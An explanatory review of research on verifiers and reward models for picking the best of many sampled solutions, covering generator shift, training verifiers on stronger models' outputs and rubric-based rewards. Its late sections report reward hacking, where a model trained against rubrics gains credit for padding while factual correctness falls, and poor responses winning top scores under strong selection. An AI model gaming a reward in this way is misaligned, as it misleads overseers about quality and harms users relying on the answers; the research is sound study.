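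In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) report a more encouraging result from having Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 solutions to each question and check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. A solution's score was the share of checks it passed. When the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model also compared them in pairs. On 15 questions from the 2024 AIME, it answered one correctly with a single attempt, four with majority voting and eight with this method.

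Zhao and colleagues then looked only at questions with at least one correct candidate in the pool. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew to 200, with the number of checks per solution held fixed. The researchers had expected it to fall, because the verifier would have more wrong solutions to reject.

A larger pool may help the verifier because correct solutions vary in quality. Some skip an important step or contain a harmless error, which makes them hard to tell from wrong ones. A larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution rigorous enough for the verifier to accept with confidence.

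A verifier can pick out a single correct solution among 200, as it did on one AIME question where the correct answer was 601 and 124 solutions gave the answer 1. The verifier scored the correct solution 0.98. The highest score for any wrong answer was 0.76, and solutions with the most common answer scored no more than 0.36. If correct solutions were equally rare in a very large pool, the verifier would have to accept them at 199 times the rate of wrong ones for an accepted solution to have an even chance of being correct. On six questions from the previous year's exam, the same prompt accepted about 93% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones at a single threshold, a ratio of only 13. The verifier therefore needed finer distinctions among high scores, which came from averaging 50 checks.

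*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, points out that a verifier can also beat majority voting by solving the question itself. That seems unlikely here, because the same model wrote and checked the solutions, and it had found the answer 601 only once in 200 tries.

### Whether the result carries over to trained verifiers

Accuracy can rise in this way even if the verifier gets no better at judging individual candidates. Verifier A from the earlier comparison passes 40% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones, on a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time. Among pools with at least one correct candidate, its accuracy is 62% with four samples and 83% with 100, because the larger pool is more likely to include a correct candidate that passes.

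A trained verifier should therefore benefit from larger pools too, provided its highest scores favour correct candidates strongly enough. But a larger pool also contains more convincing wrong solutions. Zhao and colleagues' explanation covers only the correct ones, so it doesn't show whether the verifier will rank a correct or a wrong solution first.

In the earlier experiments, trained verifiers sometimes did better with larger pools and sometimes did worse. Among problems with a correct candidate, the method that improved most in Brown and colleagues' tests solved 49% with 100 samples but 42% with 10,000. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because many of the problems that gained a correct candidate in the larger pool were very hard.

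Zhao and colleagues left out most problems where correct answers are rare. To reduce noise, they dropped questions for which 50 samples would probably be all correct or all wrong. If one in 1,000 samples is correct, 50 samples are all wrong 95% of the time. They also dropped questions that majority voting answered correctly, which removed many of the easy problems where a decline would be most likely to show. Their result therefore applies to problems where correct answers turn up fairly regularly but don't win the vote.

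Repeated checking can help trained verifiers that write out their checks, like DeepSeek's, but not those that only output a number, because they give the same score every time. Even where it helps, averaging removes only random errors. Iyengar shows that if most checks accept a wrong answer, a majority vote over more checks is even more likely to accept it. Repeated checking is also expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 50 checks on each of 200 AIME solutions take about 130 million tokens per question, or roughly $650 at the prices of the time.

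Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of pool size without pairwise comparison of the top candidates, so comparison can't explain the trend. It did improve their final results on 500 MATH problems, where the method solved 467 with comparisons and 457 without them. Majority voting solved 460. A trained verifier that scores candidates one at a time wouldn't get this benefit.

A prompted verifier has one advantage when correct answers are rare. It isn't fitted to samples that contain almost no correct solutions to hard problems, so it doesn't learn to give every solution to those problems a low score. But it can make other systematic errors. Zhao and colleagues gave difficult cases from their experiments to other models from that period, with only a simple prompt. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, and o1-preview recognised 69%.

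Their pools also stopped at 200 solutions, half the size at which accuracy peaked for Cobbe and colleagues.

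## Training a verifier on a stronger generator's outputs

A generator that rarely solves hard problems produces few correct solutions for training its verifier. A developer can get more of them from a stronger model. If the weaker model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, 100 samples will probably all be wrong, while 100 samples from a model that solves it 30% of the time will include about 30 correct solutions. Using a stronger model's solutions can also save money, because someone may already have labelled and published them.

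The drawback is generator shift: the verifier learns from one model's solutions and then ranks another's.

### Subtler mistakes

A stronger model's wrong solutions may be as useful for training a verifier as its correct ones. A weaker model's ordinary samples contain few of the convincing errors that can rank first in a large pool. If the stronger model's typical mistakes resemble those errors, training on them would reduce selection shift but add some generator shift. This is also a reason to train reward models on outputs from a strong model such as Gemini.

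A stronger model's mistakes seem harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, including GPT-4o, solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The judges were general models that wrote out their reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. To compare the generators fairly, the researchers calculated rejection rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

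A judge that accepts 32% of wrong solutions can accept correct ones at most 3.1 times as often, even if it accepts every correct one. If it accepts 83% of wrong solutions, the ratio is at most 1.2, and a larger pool would hardly help.

Zhou and colleagues also had another model look for surface errors, such as self-contradictions. Stronger generators made fewer of them. In the examples they examined, a strong model's wrong solution typically had an early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by reasoning consistent with it.

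Faulty answer keys may explain part of the difference. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct solution counts as an error, and so does a judge's decision to accept it. Strong models make few real mistakes, so these cases could be a larger share of their recorded errors. The decline in surface errors suggests that faulty keys aren't the whole explanation.

These results support only part of the argument for borrowing. The judges had no special training, so the study doesn't show that a verifier can learn to catch subtle mistakes by training on them. A verifier that can't find the case a solution misses may instead learn some incidental feature that separates similar-looking solutions with different labels. The study also doesn't compare a strong model's ordinary mistakes with the wrong solutions that rank first in a weaker model's large pools.

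### What a stronger model's solutions leave out

The weaker model makes mistakes that the stronger one almost never makes. Suppose the weaker model drops a term from an equation in 1% of its solutions, and the stronger model does so in one solution in a million. In a training set of 750,000 solutions, about 7,500 would contain this mistake if the weaker model wrote the set, and probably none or one if the stronger model did. A verifier trained on the stronger model's solutions might still detect the missing term, but only by generalising from other mistakes.

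Catching easy mistakes can account for much of a verifier's benefit. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions by two Gemma 2 models. The 27-billion-parameter model was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter one before filtering, but only 2.5 points more accurate among the solutions GPT-4o accepted. The 2.5-point gap is an average over all accepted solutions, so it doesn't measure the difference between top-ranked solutions in a large pool.

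A strong generator also produces few wrong solutions, which makes errors in the answer key more damaging. If it is right 95% of the time, only 37,500 of 750,000 training solutions are labeled wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 1.7% of problems are faulty or ambiguous. If every solution to those problems were labeled wrong, they would make up about a third of the solutions with that label. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, they would make up about 2%.

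Automatic step labels cause a different problem because they depend on the model that finishes the solution. A strong model may correct a faulty step later in the solution, so the step gets a good label. A weaker model that writes the same step may carry the error through to its final answer.

A verifier may also learn to recognise which model wrote a solution instead of checking whether it is right. Authorship doesn't help predict the labels if all the training solutions come from one model, but it does if they come from models of different ability. Suppose half the training solutions come from a model that is right 90% of the time, and half from one that is right 20% of the time. A verifier that identified only the author would score a random correct solution above a random wrong one about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. In a pool written entirely by the weaker model, it would do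 no better than chance, and it might score some solutions higher because they resembled the stronger model's style.

Reward models can easily learn to tell which model wrote a solution when training encourages it. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on solutions by a larger Llama model (the teacher) and a smaller one (the student). They taught the reward models to prefer the teacher's correct solutions to the student's correct ones, because they expected the teacher's reasoning to be more reliable. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the reward model told the two models' correct solutions apart with 94% accuracy on GSM8K, but told the student's correct solutions from its wrong ones with only 68% accuracy. Telling teacher from student was the easier task in seven of the eight combinations of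 models and datasets. An ordinary verifier isn't explicitly trained to prefer one model's solutions, but the labels in a badly balanced training set could have the same effect.

### GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's pools

Snell and colleagues trained a process verifier on PRM800K, the publicly released human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected for GPT-4's solutions. They found it largely ineffective on pools of samples from PaLM 2, a weaker model, and even best-of-n easily exploited its errors. They suggest the change of generator as the likely cause, but they don't test that explanation separately or give accuracy figures for this verifier.

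The replacement verifier was trained on PaLM 2's own solutions, with a different kind of label. The researchers sampled 16 solutions per question and had PaLM 2 finish each partial solution 16 times. They labeled each step with the share of those attempts that reached the right answer. These labels estimate how likely PaLM 2 is to succeed from that step, whereas PRM800K's human labels record whether the step is sound. If a sound step leads to a calculation that PaLM 2 usually gets wrong, people would give it a good label and the automatic method would give it a low one.

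The selection of solutions also changed. PRM800K consists mostly of wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly, while the replacement verifier was trained on a random sample of solutions, excluding those without a readable answer. Any of these changes could have helped.

A mismatch in format is a less likely cause. Snell and colleagues showed PaLM 2 four correct solutions from PRM800K to get it to write in steps, so its solutions probably had much the same format as GPT-4's.

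The verifier's underlying model could matter more. Lightman and colleagues' process verifier, which did well on large pools of GPT-4's solutions, started from GPT-4. Its success fits the generator-shift explanation, because the training solutions and the pools came from closely related models, but GPT-4 was also a stronger starting point for a verifier. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a later experiment in which a verifier built on a Qwen mathematics model and trained on PRM800K generalised better than verifiers built on Mistral and Llama models. Training on GPT-4's solutions can therefore help a verifier rank other models' outputs, at least when the verifier starts from a capable model.

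Snell and colleagues also tested a less drastic change of generator. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its own answers, then ranked the revised solutions with the process verifier trained on the original model's outputs. It did worse than an outcome verifier trained on the revision model's outputs. On the original model's solutions, the process verifier had clearly beaten an outcome verifier trained on the same model, so the change of generator probably reduced its accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because the new outcome verifier also received the model's earlier attempts as input, which helped slightly. The test also applied a verifier trained on the original model to an improved one, whereas a verifier borrowed from a stronger model is applied to a weaker one.

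### Verifiers trained on Mistral and DeepSeek solutions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report best-of-n results for several pairings in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They collected solutions from two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics and DeepSeek's mathematics model. For each problem, they sampled 15 solutions and had the same model generate 16 completions from each step. Each training set had about 260,000 examples with 1.5 million step labels, and the main verifiers all started from Llama-3.1-8B.

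The study's main purpose was to test a new way of turning those 16 attempts into a label. If a share p of them succeeds, the label is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

When η is close to zero, the label is close to p, which the researchers call a soft label. When η is very large, the label approaches 1 if any attempt succeeds, which is a hard label. They used η = 2 for the Mistral solutions and η = 10 for the DeepSeek solutions. A step from which a quarter of attempts succeed therefore gets a label of 0.48 in the Mistral set and 0.86 in the DeepSeek set, so the two sets differ in how steps are labeled as well as in which model wrote the solutions.

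The researchers ranked each solution in the pool by its lowest step score. The table gives the results for verifiers trained with the new labels.

| Training solutions | Pool | Benchmark | Single answer | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Same Mistral model | GSM8K | 78.1% | 86.0% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Mistral | Same Mistral model | MATH500 | 29.4% | 34.8% | 39.1% | 41.3% |
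| DeepSeek | Same DeepSeek model | GSM8K | 82.0% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek | Same DeepSeek model | MATH500 | 42.8% | 50.8% | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral | DeepSeek after reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 88.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Mistral | DeepSeek after reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 51.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek | OpenMath2, a Llama model | MATH500 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 70.4% |

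When the training solutions and the pool came from the same model, accuracy rose up to 64 samples. It also kept rising, but more slowly, when the Mistral-trained verifier ranked the DeepSeek model's solutions. With OpenMath2, accuracy reached 70.4% at eight samples and then stopped improving.

Verifiers trained on the same solutions with other kinds of labels did worse. On OpenMath2's pools, the soft-label verifier peaked at 69.3% with 16 samples and fell to 68.3% with 64. The hard-label verifier fell from 69.7% to 68.8%.

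The outcome verifier had the clearest reversal. It was trained on Mistral solutions, and the accuracy of its selected answers kept improving up to 64 samples on the Mistral model's pools. On the DeepSeek model's pools, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 89.1% with eight samples and ended at 88.1%, about the same as a single answer. On MATH500, it peaked at 55.2% with 16 samples and fell to 53.4%.

Generator shift could explain this reversal, but the DeepSeek model also solved many more problems on its first try. Lightman and colleagues found that accuracy can decline on easy problems even when the verifier learned from the generator's own solutions.

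Some verifiers also stopped improving on outputs from the same generator they were trained on. A 1-billion-parameter verifier trained on Mistral solutions peaked at 37.0% with 16 samples on the Mistral model's own MATH500 pools and ended at 36.3%. The drop is within the variation between repeated runs, but the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter verifiers kept improving. A plateau on another model's outputs is therefore only weak evidence that changing the generator caused the plateau.

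Zhang and colleagues did not use their DeepSeek-trained verifier to rank the weaker Mistral model's pools. In both of their cross-generator pairings, the pool came from a stronger model than the training solutions did. They suggest, plausibly, that a verifier trained on a weaker model gives low scores to steps that the weaker model couldn't finish correctly but a stronger model could. When the training solutions come from the stronger model instead, the labels might give high scores to steps that only that model could finish.

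### Public verifiers on unfamiliar generators

Liu and colleagues tested seven public process verifiers on outputs from generators the verifiers had not been trained to rank, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most budgets ran from 4 to 256 samples or beams. With the Llama generator, searches guided by three verifiers trained on Mistral or DeepSeek solutions did worse than majority voting. Searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math verifiers improved considerably with larger budgets.

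The Qwen2.5-Math verifiers show that a verifier trained on stronger models' outputs can guide a weaker model well, in contrast to the PRM800K verifier of Snell and colleagues. The Qwen verifiers learned from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, one of which answers 79.8% of MATH-500 correctly in one try, compared with 49.8% for the Llama generator.

But the stronger training solutions may not be the reason, because the Qwen2.5-Math verifiers also started from strong mathematics models, and their developers used a language model to remove faulty steps that automatic labelling had marked as good. Liu and colleagues think this cleaning made high scores more trustworthy. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the top-scored solution was right on 87.4% to 87.8% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the method of combining step scores, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote over the same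 candidates. With Skywork's 7-billion-parameter verifier, the top-scored solution was right 83.0% to 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the vote.

Two of the verifiers came from the RLHFlow project and started from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one was trained on the Mistral model's solutions and the other on the DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek solutions were longer, averaging 333 tokens compared with 237. Searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained verifier also used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by the Mistral-trained one. In one example, the Mistral-trained verifier gave high scores to short solutions and led the search to a wrong answer, while the search guided by the DeepSeek-trained verifier reached the correct answer.

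Liu and colleagues suspect that the verifiers picked up a preference for the length of their training solutions. If so, a verifier trained on a strong model's long solutions might favour a weaker model's longest attempts whether or not they are correct. This preference would matter more in best-of-n as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme lengths.

Liu and colleagues also treat it as established that a verifier is more accurate at scoring solutions from the model whose solutions it was trained on. They cite two works for the harm from generator shift, but in one of them Snell and colleagues only hypothesised this harm. Liu and colleagues' own experiments show that some verifiers generalise poorly, but don't separate the effect of the training solutions from the effects of the labels and the underlying model.

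### Rewards for reinforcement learning

Two studies varied the source of the solutions used to train the verifier while keeping the model they were trying to improve the same. Both used the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, so they provide only indirect evidence about best-of-n.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to improve Qwen3-1.7B, using solutions from Qwen3-1.7B itself, a weaker Llama 3 model, or the stronger Qwen3-8B. Only the reward model trained on Qwen3-1.7B's own solutions improved it. This is the most direct evidence against training a verifier on a stronger model's outputs. In their main recipe, a large language model labelled the solutions, and the researchers balanced the numbers of correct and wrong ones. If the comparison followed the same recipe, a shortage of wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B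 can't explain why training on its solutions didn't help.

The difference was much smaller in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student scored 61.4% on GSM8K without a learned reward. It scored 62.9% with a reward model trained only on a 70-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, and 64.1% with the full method, which relied mainly on the student's own solutions. Chance could explain the 1.2-point gap between the last two scores. The full method also included the teacher's correct solutions and used an additional training objective, so the student's solutions may not account for the whole difference.

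In reinforcement learning, the generator changes in response to the verifier's scores, so it can drift toward outputs that neither model produced during the verifier's training. The generator stays fixed in best-of-n, so a verifier that fails as a training reward might still rank the generator's solutions well.

### Why a large generator with a small verifier settles little

Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier beat a small generator with a large verifier. They trained each verifier on solutions from the same generator whose pools it later ranked, so neither combination involved generator shift, and the result doesn't show that training on a stronger model's solutions helps.

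The larger generator also produced better pools, which can outweigh a worse verifier. For example, if the large generator is right half the time and its verifier gives top scores to correct solutions at twice the rate of wrong ones, the limit formula gives an accuracy of 67% in a very large pool. If the small generator is right 20% of the time and its verifier gives top scores to correct solutions at four times the rate of wrong ones, accuracy approaches only 50%, even though this verifier is better. Cobbe and colleagues would have had to give both verifiers the same pools to learn anything about the effect of the training solutions.

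### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies trained one verifier on each of two generators' outputs and then had both verifiers rank both generators' pools. That experiment would separate the effect of the training solutions' quality from the accuracy lost when a verifier ranks outputs from a generator it wasn't trained on.

The researchers would train one verifier on the weaker generator's solutions and another on the stronger generator's, starting from the same model and using the same problems. For each problem, the two training sets would have the same number of correct solutions and the same number of wrong ones. The labels should also come from the same source, such as a carefully checked answer key. If the researchers wanted automatic step labels, a third model should finish all the partial solutions so that both sets are labeled the same way.

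Here are two invented sets of results at one pool size:

| Result | Verifier's training solutions | Accuracy on W's pools | Accuracy on S's pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | W | 50% | 70% |
| First | S | 44% | 76% |
| Second | W | 50% | 70% |
| Second | S | 54% | 76% |

In the first result, each verifier does better on the generator it learned from. Write A(t, p) for the accuracy of a verifier trained on t's solutions when it ranks p's pools. The average cost of generator shift is

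$$\frac{A(W,W)+A(S,S)-A(W,S)-A(S,W)}{2}$$

which is 6 percentage points here. A developer who plans to use W should train on W's solutions. In the second result, the verifier trained on S's solutions does better on both generators. The average cost of generator shift is only 1 point, and the developer should borrow from S. Ranking only S's pools would not distinguish the two results, because those accuracies are identical.

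To keep the numbers of correct and wrong solutions equal, the researchers could use only problems that both models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. This excludes the hard problems where S's solutions could help most, so they would need to repeat the experiment with those problems included. If the verifier trained on S's solutions then improved much more than the other, the correct solutions to hard problems would probably be the reason.

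If S's correct solutions were paired with W's wrong ones to fill the gap, authorship would perfectly predict the label on any problem that W never solves. Including S's wrong solutions to the same problem would mean that training also rewards the verifier for using the reasoning.

The pools need to contain thousands of samples, because two verifiers can perform alike with 64 samples and differ greatly with 3,200. With 500 problems and 10,000 samples per problem from each of the two generators, the researchers would have to generate 10 million solutions and score each with both verifiers. If exactly one of the verifiers chose correctly on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 1.4 percentage points. An error that small would be enough to detect the 6-point difference on W's pools in the first result, but the 4-point difference in the second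 would be less certain. The researchers would also need to train several copies of each verifier, since two copies trained on the same solutions can rank the top candidates differently by chance.

A verifier trained in rounds on W's own high-scoring errors would be a useful addition, because it could learn from subtle mistakes while the generator stays the same.

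## Learning to tell excellent responses from good ones

Most of the experiments so far used problems with right and wrong answers. With medical advice and written explanations, two responses can both be sound while one is clearly better. To pick the best response from a large pool, a reward model has to rank good responses against each other. A weak generator's own samples include few excellent responses to learn from. A stronger model can supply them, but training on its responses introduces generator shift.

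Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the harm, and that written criteria make better use of a stronger model's responses than an ordinary reward model does. Their experiments used reinforcement learning, but their theory also applies to best-of-n with a small change.

### Why the highest scores count most

The training they analyse maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained generator from the original one. The optimal generator multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty for moving away from the original generator, and so strong optimisation of the score.

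Zhang and colleagues express a response's true quality as its rank among the original generator's responses, from 0 to 1, and assume that the scores have the same even distribution. Write g(u) for the true rank of a response with score u, so that g(u) = u for a perfect reward model. After training, the average true rank is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

This is also the chance that a response from the trained generator beats one from the original. An error at the very top of the scores counts about 148 times as much as an equal error at the median when β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as much when β = 0.05.

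For best-of-n, the corresponding average is $\int_0^1 g(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$. The two are close when β is 1/n. For example, at β = 0.01 the divergence from the original generator is 3.61, compared with 3.62 for best-of-100.

The paper plots what this implies for several kinds of error. A reward model that orders the top 10% of responses correctly gets close to the best possible win rate under moderately strong optimisation, even if it misorders all the others. A model that misorders the top responses looks acceptable under weak optimisation but does worse as optimisation gets stronger.

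A response's weight in the formula depends on its score, which may differ from its true quality. Giving an excellent response a low score does little harm if other excellent responses score high, but giving a poor response a top score does a lot.

### Reversing the order of the best responses

In one of the paper's cases, the scores reverse the order of the top tenth of responses, so the best response gets the score a 90th-percentile response should get, and a 90th-percentile response gets the highest score. However strong the selection, the top-scoring response is better than 90% of the generator's output.

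The table compares this with a reward model that orders responses correctly, except that it scores the worst 0.1% above all the others. Each figure is the average true rank of the response that best-of-n returns.

| Pool size | Perfect order | Top tenth reversed | Worst 0.1% scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
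| 400 | 99.8% | 90.2% | 66.9% |
| 3,200 | nearly 100% | 90.0% | 4.1% |

If a reward model ranks the top tenth of responses in reverse order, it will pick one near the 90th percentile from a large pool. A perfect reward model would reach that level on average with only nine samples, so most of the pool is wasted. The chosen response is still good by the generator's standards, though. Severe failure requires poor responses to get the highest scores, so the paper's explanation of reward over-optimisation, that reward models can't tell excellent responses from merely great ones, can account for only part of it.

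A response's rank doesn't show how good it is, though. If a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, its 90th-percentile response is wrong, and reversing the order of the top tenth would put a wrong response first.

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses get the same score, whatever their length or style. Under this assumption, a developer who knew the pattern of errors could correct them by remapping the scores, for instance by flipping a reversed top tenth back into the right order. Real reward models can give a long, mediocre response the same score as a short, excellent one, and no remapping can separate those two.

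Without this assumption, the formulas still hold and still emphasize high scores if g(u) is the average true rank of all responses with score u. But a reward model that can order excellent responses by quality is no longer guaranteed to keep poor ones below them.

### Reward models trained on Gemini's responses

Zhang and colleagues tested generator shift directly, using 5,000 medical prompts and Qwen3-8B-Base as the generator. For each prompt, they drew either two responses from this generator or two from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better response. They trained reward models on these pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used each reward model to train the generator by reinforcement learning.

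The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to compare the trained generator's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model, on 1,000 new prompts. They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| Reward model's training pairs | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's own responses | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
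| Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Training on Gemini's responses gave a lower win rate and a lower HealthBench score than training on the generator's own responses. Adding Gemini's responses to the generator's own raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. The researchers conclude that the added pairs trained the reward model to reward superficial features that a language-model judge scores highly.

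That explanation is plausible, but the mixed set was also twice as large. No reward model was trained on 10,000 pairs of the generator's own responses, so some of the extra 3.9 percentage points may come from having more data. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two of these win rates is about two points, not counting variation between training runs.

The result for Gemini's responses alone also has more than one possible cause. Two Gemini responses to the same prompt are usually both good, so GPT-4.1 had to make finer distinctions and probably made more mistakes. The pairs also contained few of the weaker generator's blunders. Process verifiers trained on another model's outputs had similar difficulties in some earlier experiments.

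### Turning a comparison into a list of criteria

The alternative is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1-mini checks a response against the list, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of them all. The researchers build the list as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and writes a first list.
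2. Strong models write a set of candidate responses.
3. The current list scores those candidates, and the two with the highest scores go forward.
4. GPT-4.1 compares these two, looks for what makes them different, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
5. The revised list scores the candidates again, and steps 3 and 4 repeat with the new top two.

A stronger model's style has less influence here than in an ordinary reward model. If the list gives credit for recommending a scan, a weak generator can get that credit in its own words. Repeating the comparison also focuses effort on the responses that are hardest to tell apart.

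In one of the paper's examples, a young girl has had repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye and has used decongestants. She now has severe chills, double vision when looking sideways and a swollen-looking optic disc. Two Gemini responses diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. The first list has nine criteria with a total weight of 20, and both responses score 18, losing points only for omitting a medical disclaimer.

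Only one response called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added that as a criterion with weight 2. It also added a criterion with weight 1 for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. On the revised list of 12 criteria, the first response scores 25 out of 27 and the second 22.

The imaging criterion draws a sensible medical distinction, but the scoring is less convincing. The first response, as printed in the paper, names only one cranial nerve and never mentions the eye pain or the decongestants, yet it gets credit for discussing the other nerves and the cause of the pain. The paper may have shortened the response. Scored as printed, it would lose four points and drop to 21, one below the second response.

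### Results with better and more varied comparisons

The researchers trained the same generator with lists made in five ways. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for "good" pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for "great" pairs. The most varied version drew its candidates from 16 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers supplemented the medical prompts with two sets of general prompts, one hand-selected and one from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots.

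| Training | Selected prompts, win rate | LMArena, win rate | Medical, win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| First list only | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0.2912 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
| Four great pairs from 16 models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.3513 |

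The first list alone doubled the untrained generator's medical win rate, but it did worse than the reward model trained on the generator's own responses, which had a medical win rate of 26.8%. Comparing one pair of great responses roughly closed that gap, and further comparisons produced a clear advantage on both medical measures. The rise from 21.7% to 34.4% is too large to be chance, although some individual steps in the table could be.

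In longer medical runs, the win rate began to fall after about 60 training steps with the first list or a list revised once. With the list from repeated, varied comparisons, it began to fall only after about 160 steps.

The researchers also checked how often each list agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the first list to 49.2% with four great pairs and 47.9% with the 16-model version. On pairs from the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9% with four great pairs and 69.8% with the 16-model version.

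The researchers counted ties as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that the lists did worse than guessing. A list that ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 70% of the others scores 49%. Counting ties this way also makes the improvement hard to interpret. A meaningless criterion that broke ties at random on 18% of the pairs would add nine percentage points, about as much as the four great pairs did. The better training results suggest that the new criteria did more than break ties at random.

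Breaking ties also matters in best-of-n. If 2% of a generator's responses meet every criterion, a pool of 3,200 contains about 64 with full marks, and the choice among them is random. A longer list of criteria can separate them if the extra criteria reflect real differences in quality. These tests don't show how well the longer lists would separate such responses, because the "strong" pairs were ordinary responses from Qwen3-8B, not the top of a large pool.

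### When meeting the criteria makes a response worse

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the win rates, which the researchers chose to avoid disagreements between a criteria writer and a separate judge. But if GPT-4.1 overvalues some feature, such as thoroughness, it will write criteria that reward that feature and then judge the resulting responses to be better. The HealthBench gains are more independent evidence because physicians wrote those criteria, although those criteria also mostly reward responses for what they include.

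Three of the same researchers also worked on a 2026 Scale AI study that used a broader set of judges, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluate the responses. The study is not a replication, because it trained with existing lists of criteria instead of building lists by comparing strong responses.

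When GPT-4o-mini checked the criteria during training, much of the apparent improvement was false. Early in medical training, all three judges rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly accepted as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. Its most common mistake was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

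Even with the stronger checker, the judges preferred the trained model's medical responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the list, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the lists rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. A response could therefore earn full marks while adding false or irrelevant claims. In a large pool, these poor responses could get the highest scores, and best-of-n would then select them.

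Zhang and colleagues did see win rates rise when GPT-4.1 judged responses without a list, so the two studies seem to disagree. One likely reason is that Qwen3-8B-Base had a lot of room to improve, having won only 10.8% of its medical comparisons before training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-trained. The lists and judges also differed, so it is unclear whether comparing strong responses avoids the problem.

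Adding up the weights creates another weakness, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the medical example, a response that wrongly names orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye, as the main diagnosis and discusses the blood clot only as a dangerous alternative could still score 18 out of 27. A brief, correct response that names the clot, calls it an emergency, explains the double vision, and asks for imaging and antibiotics would score only 16.

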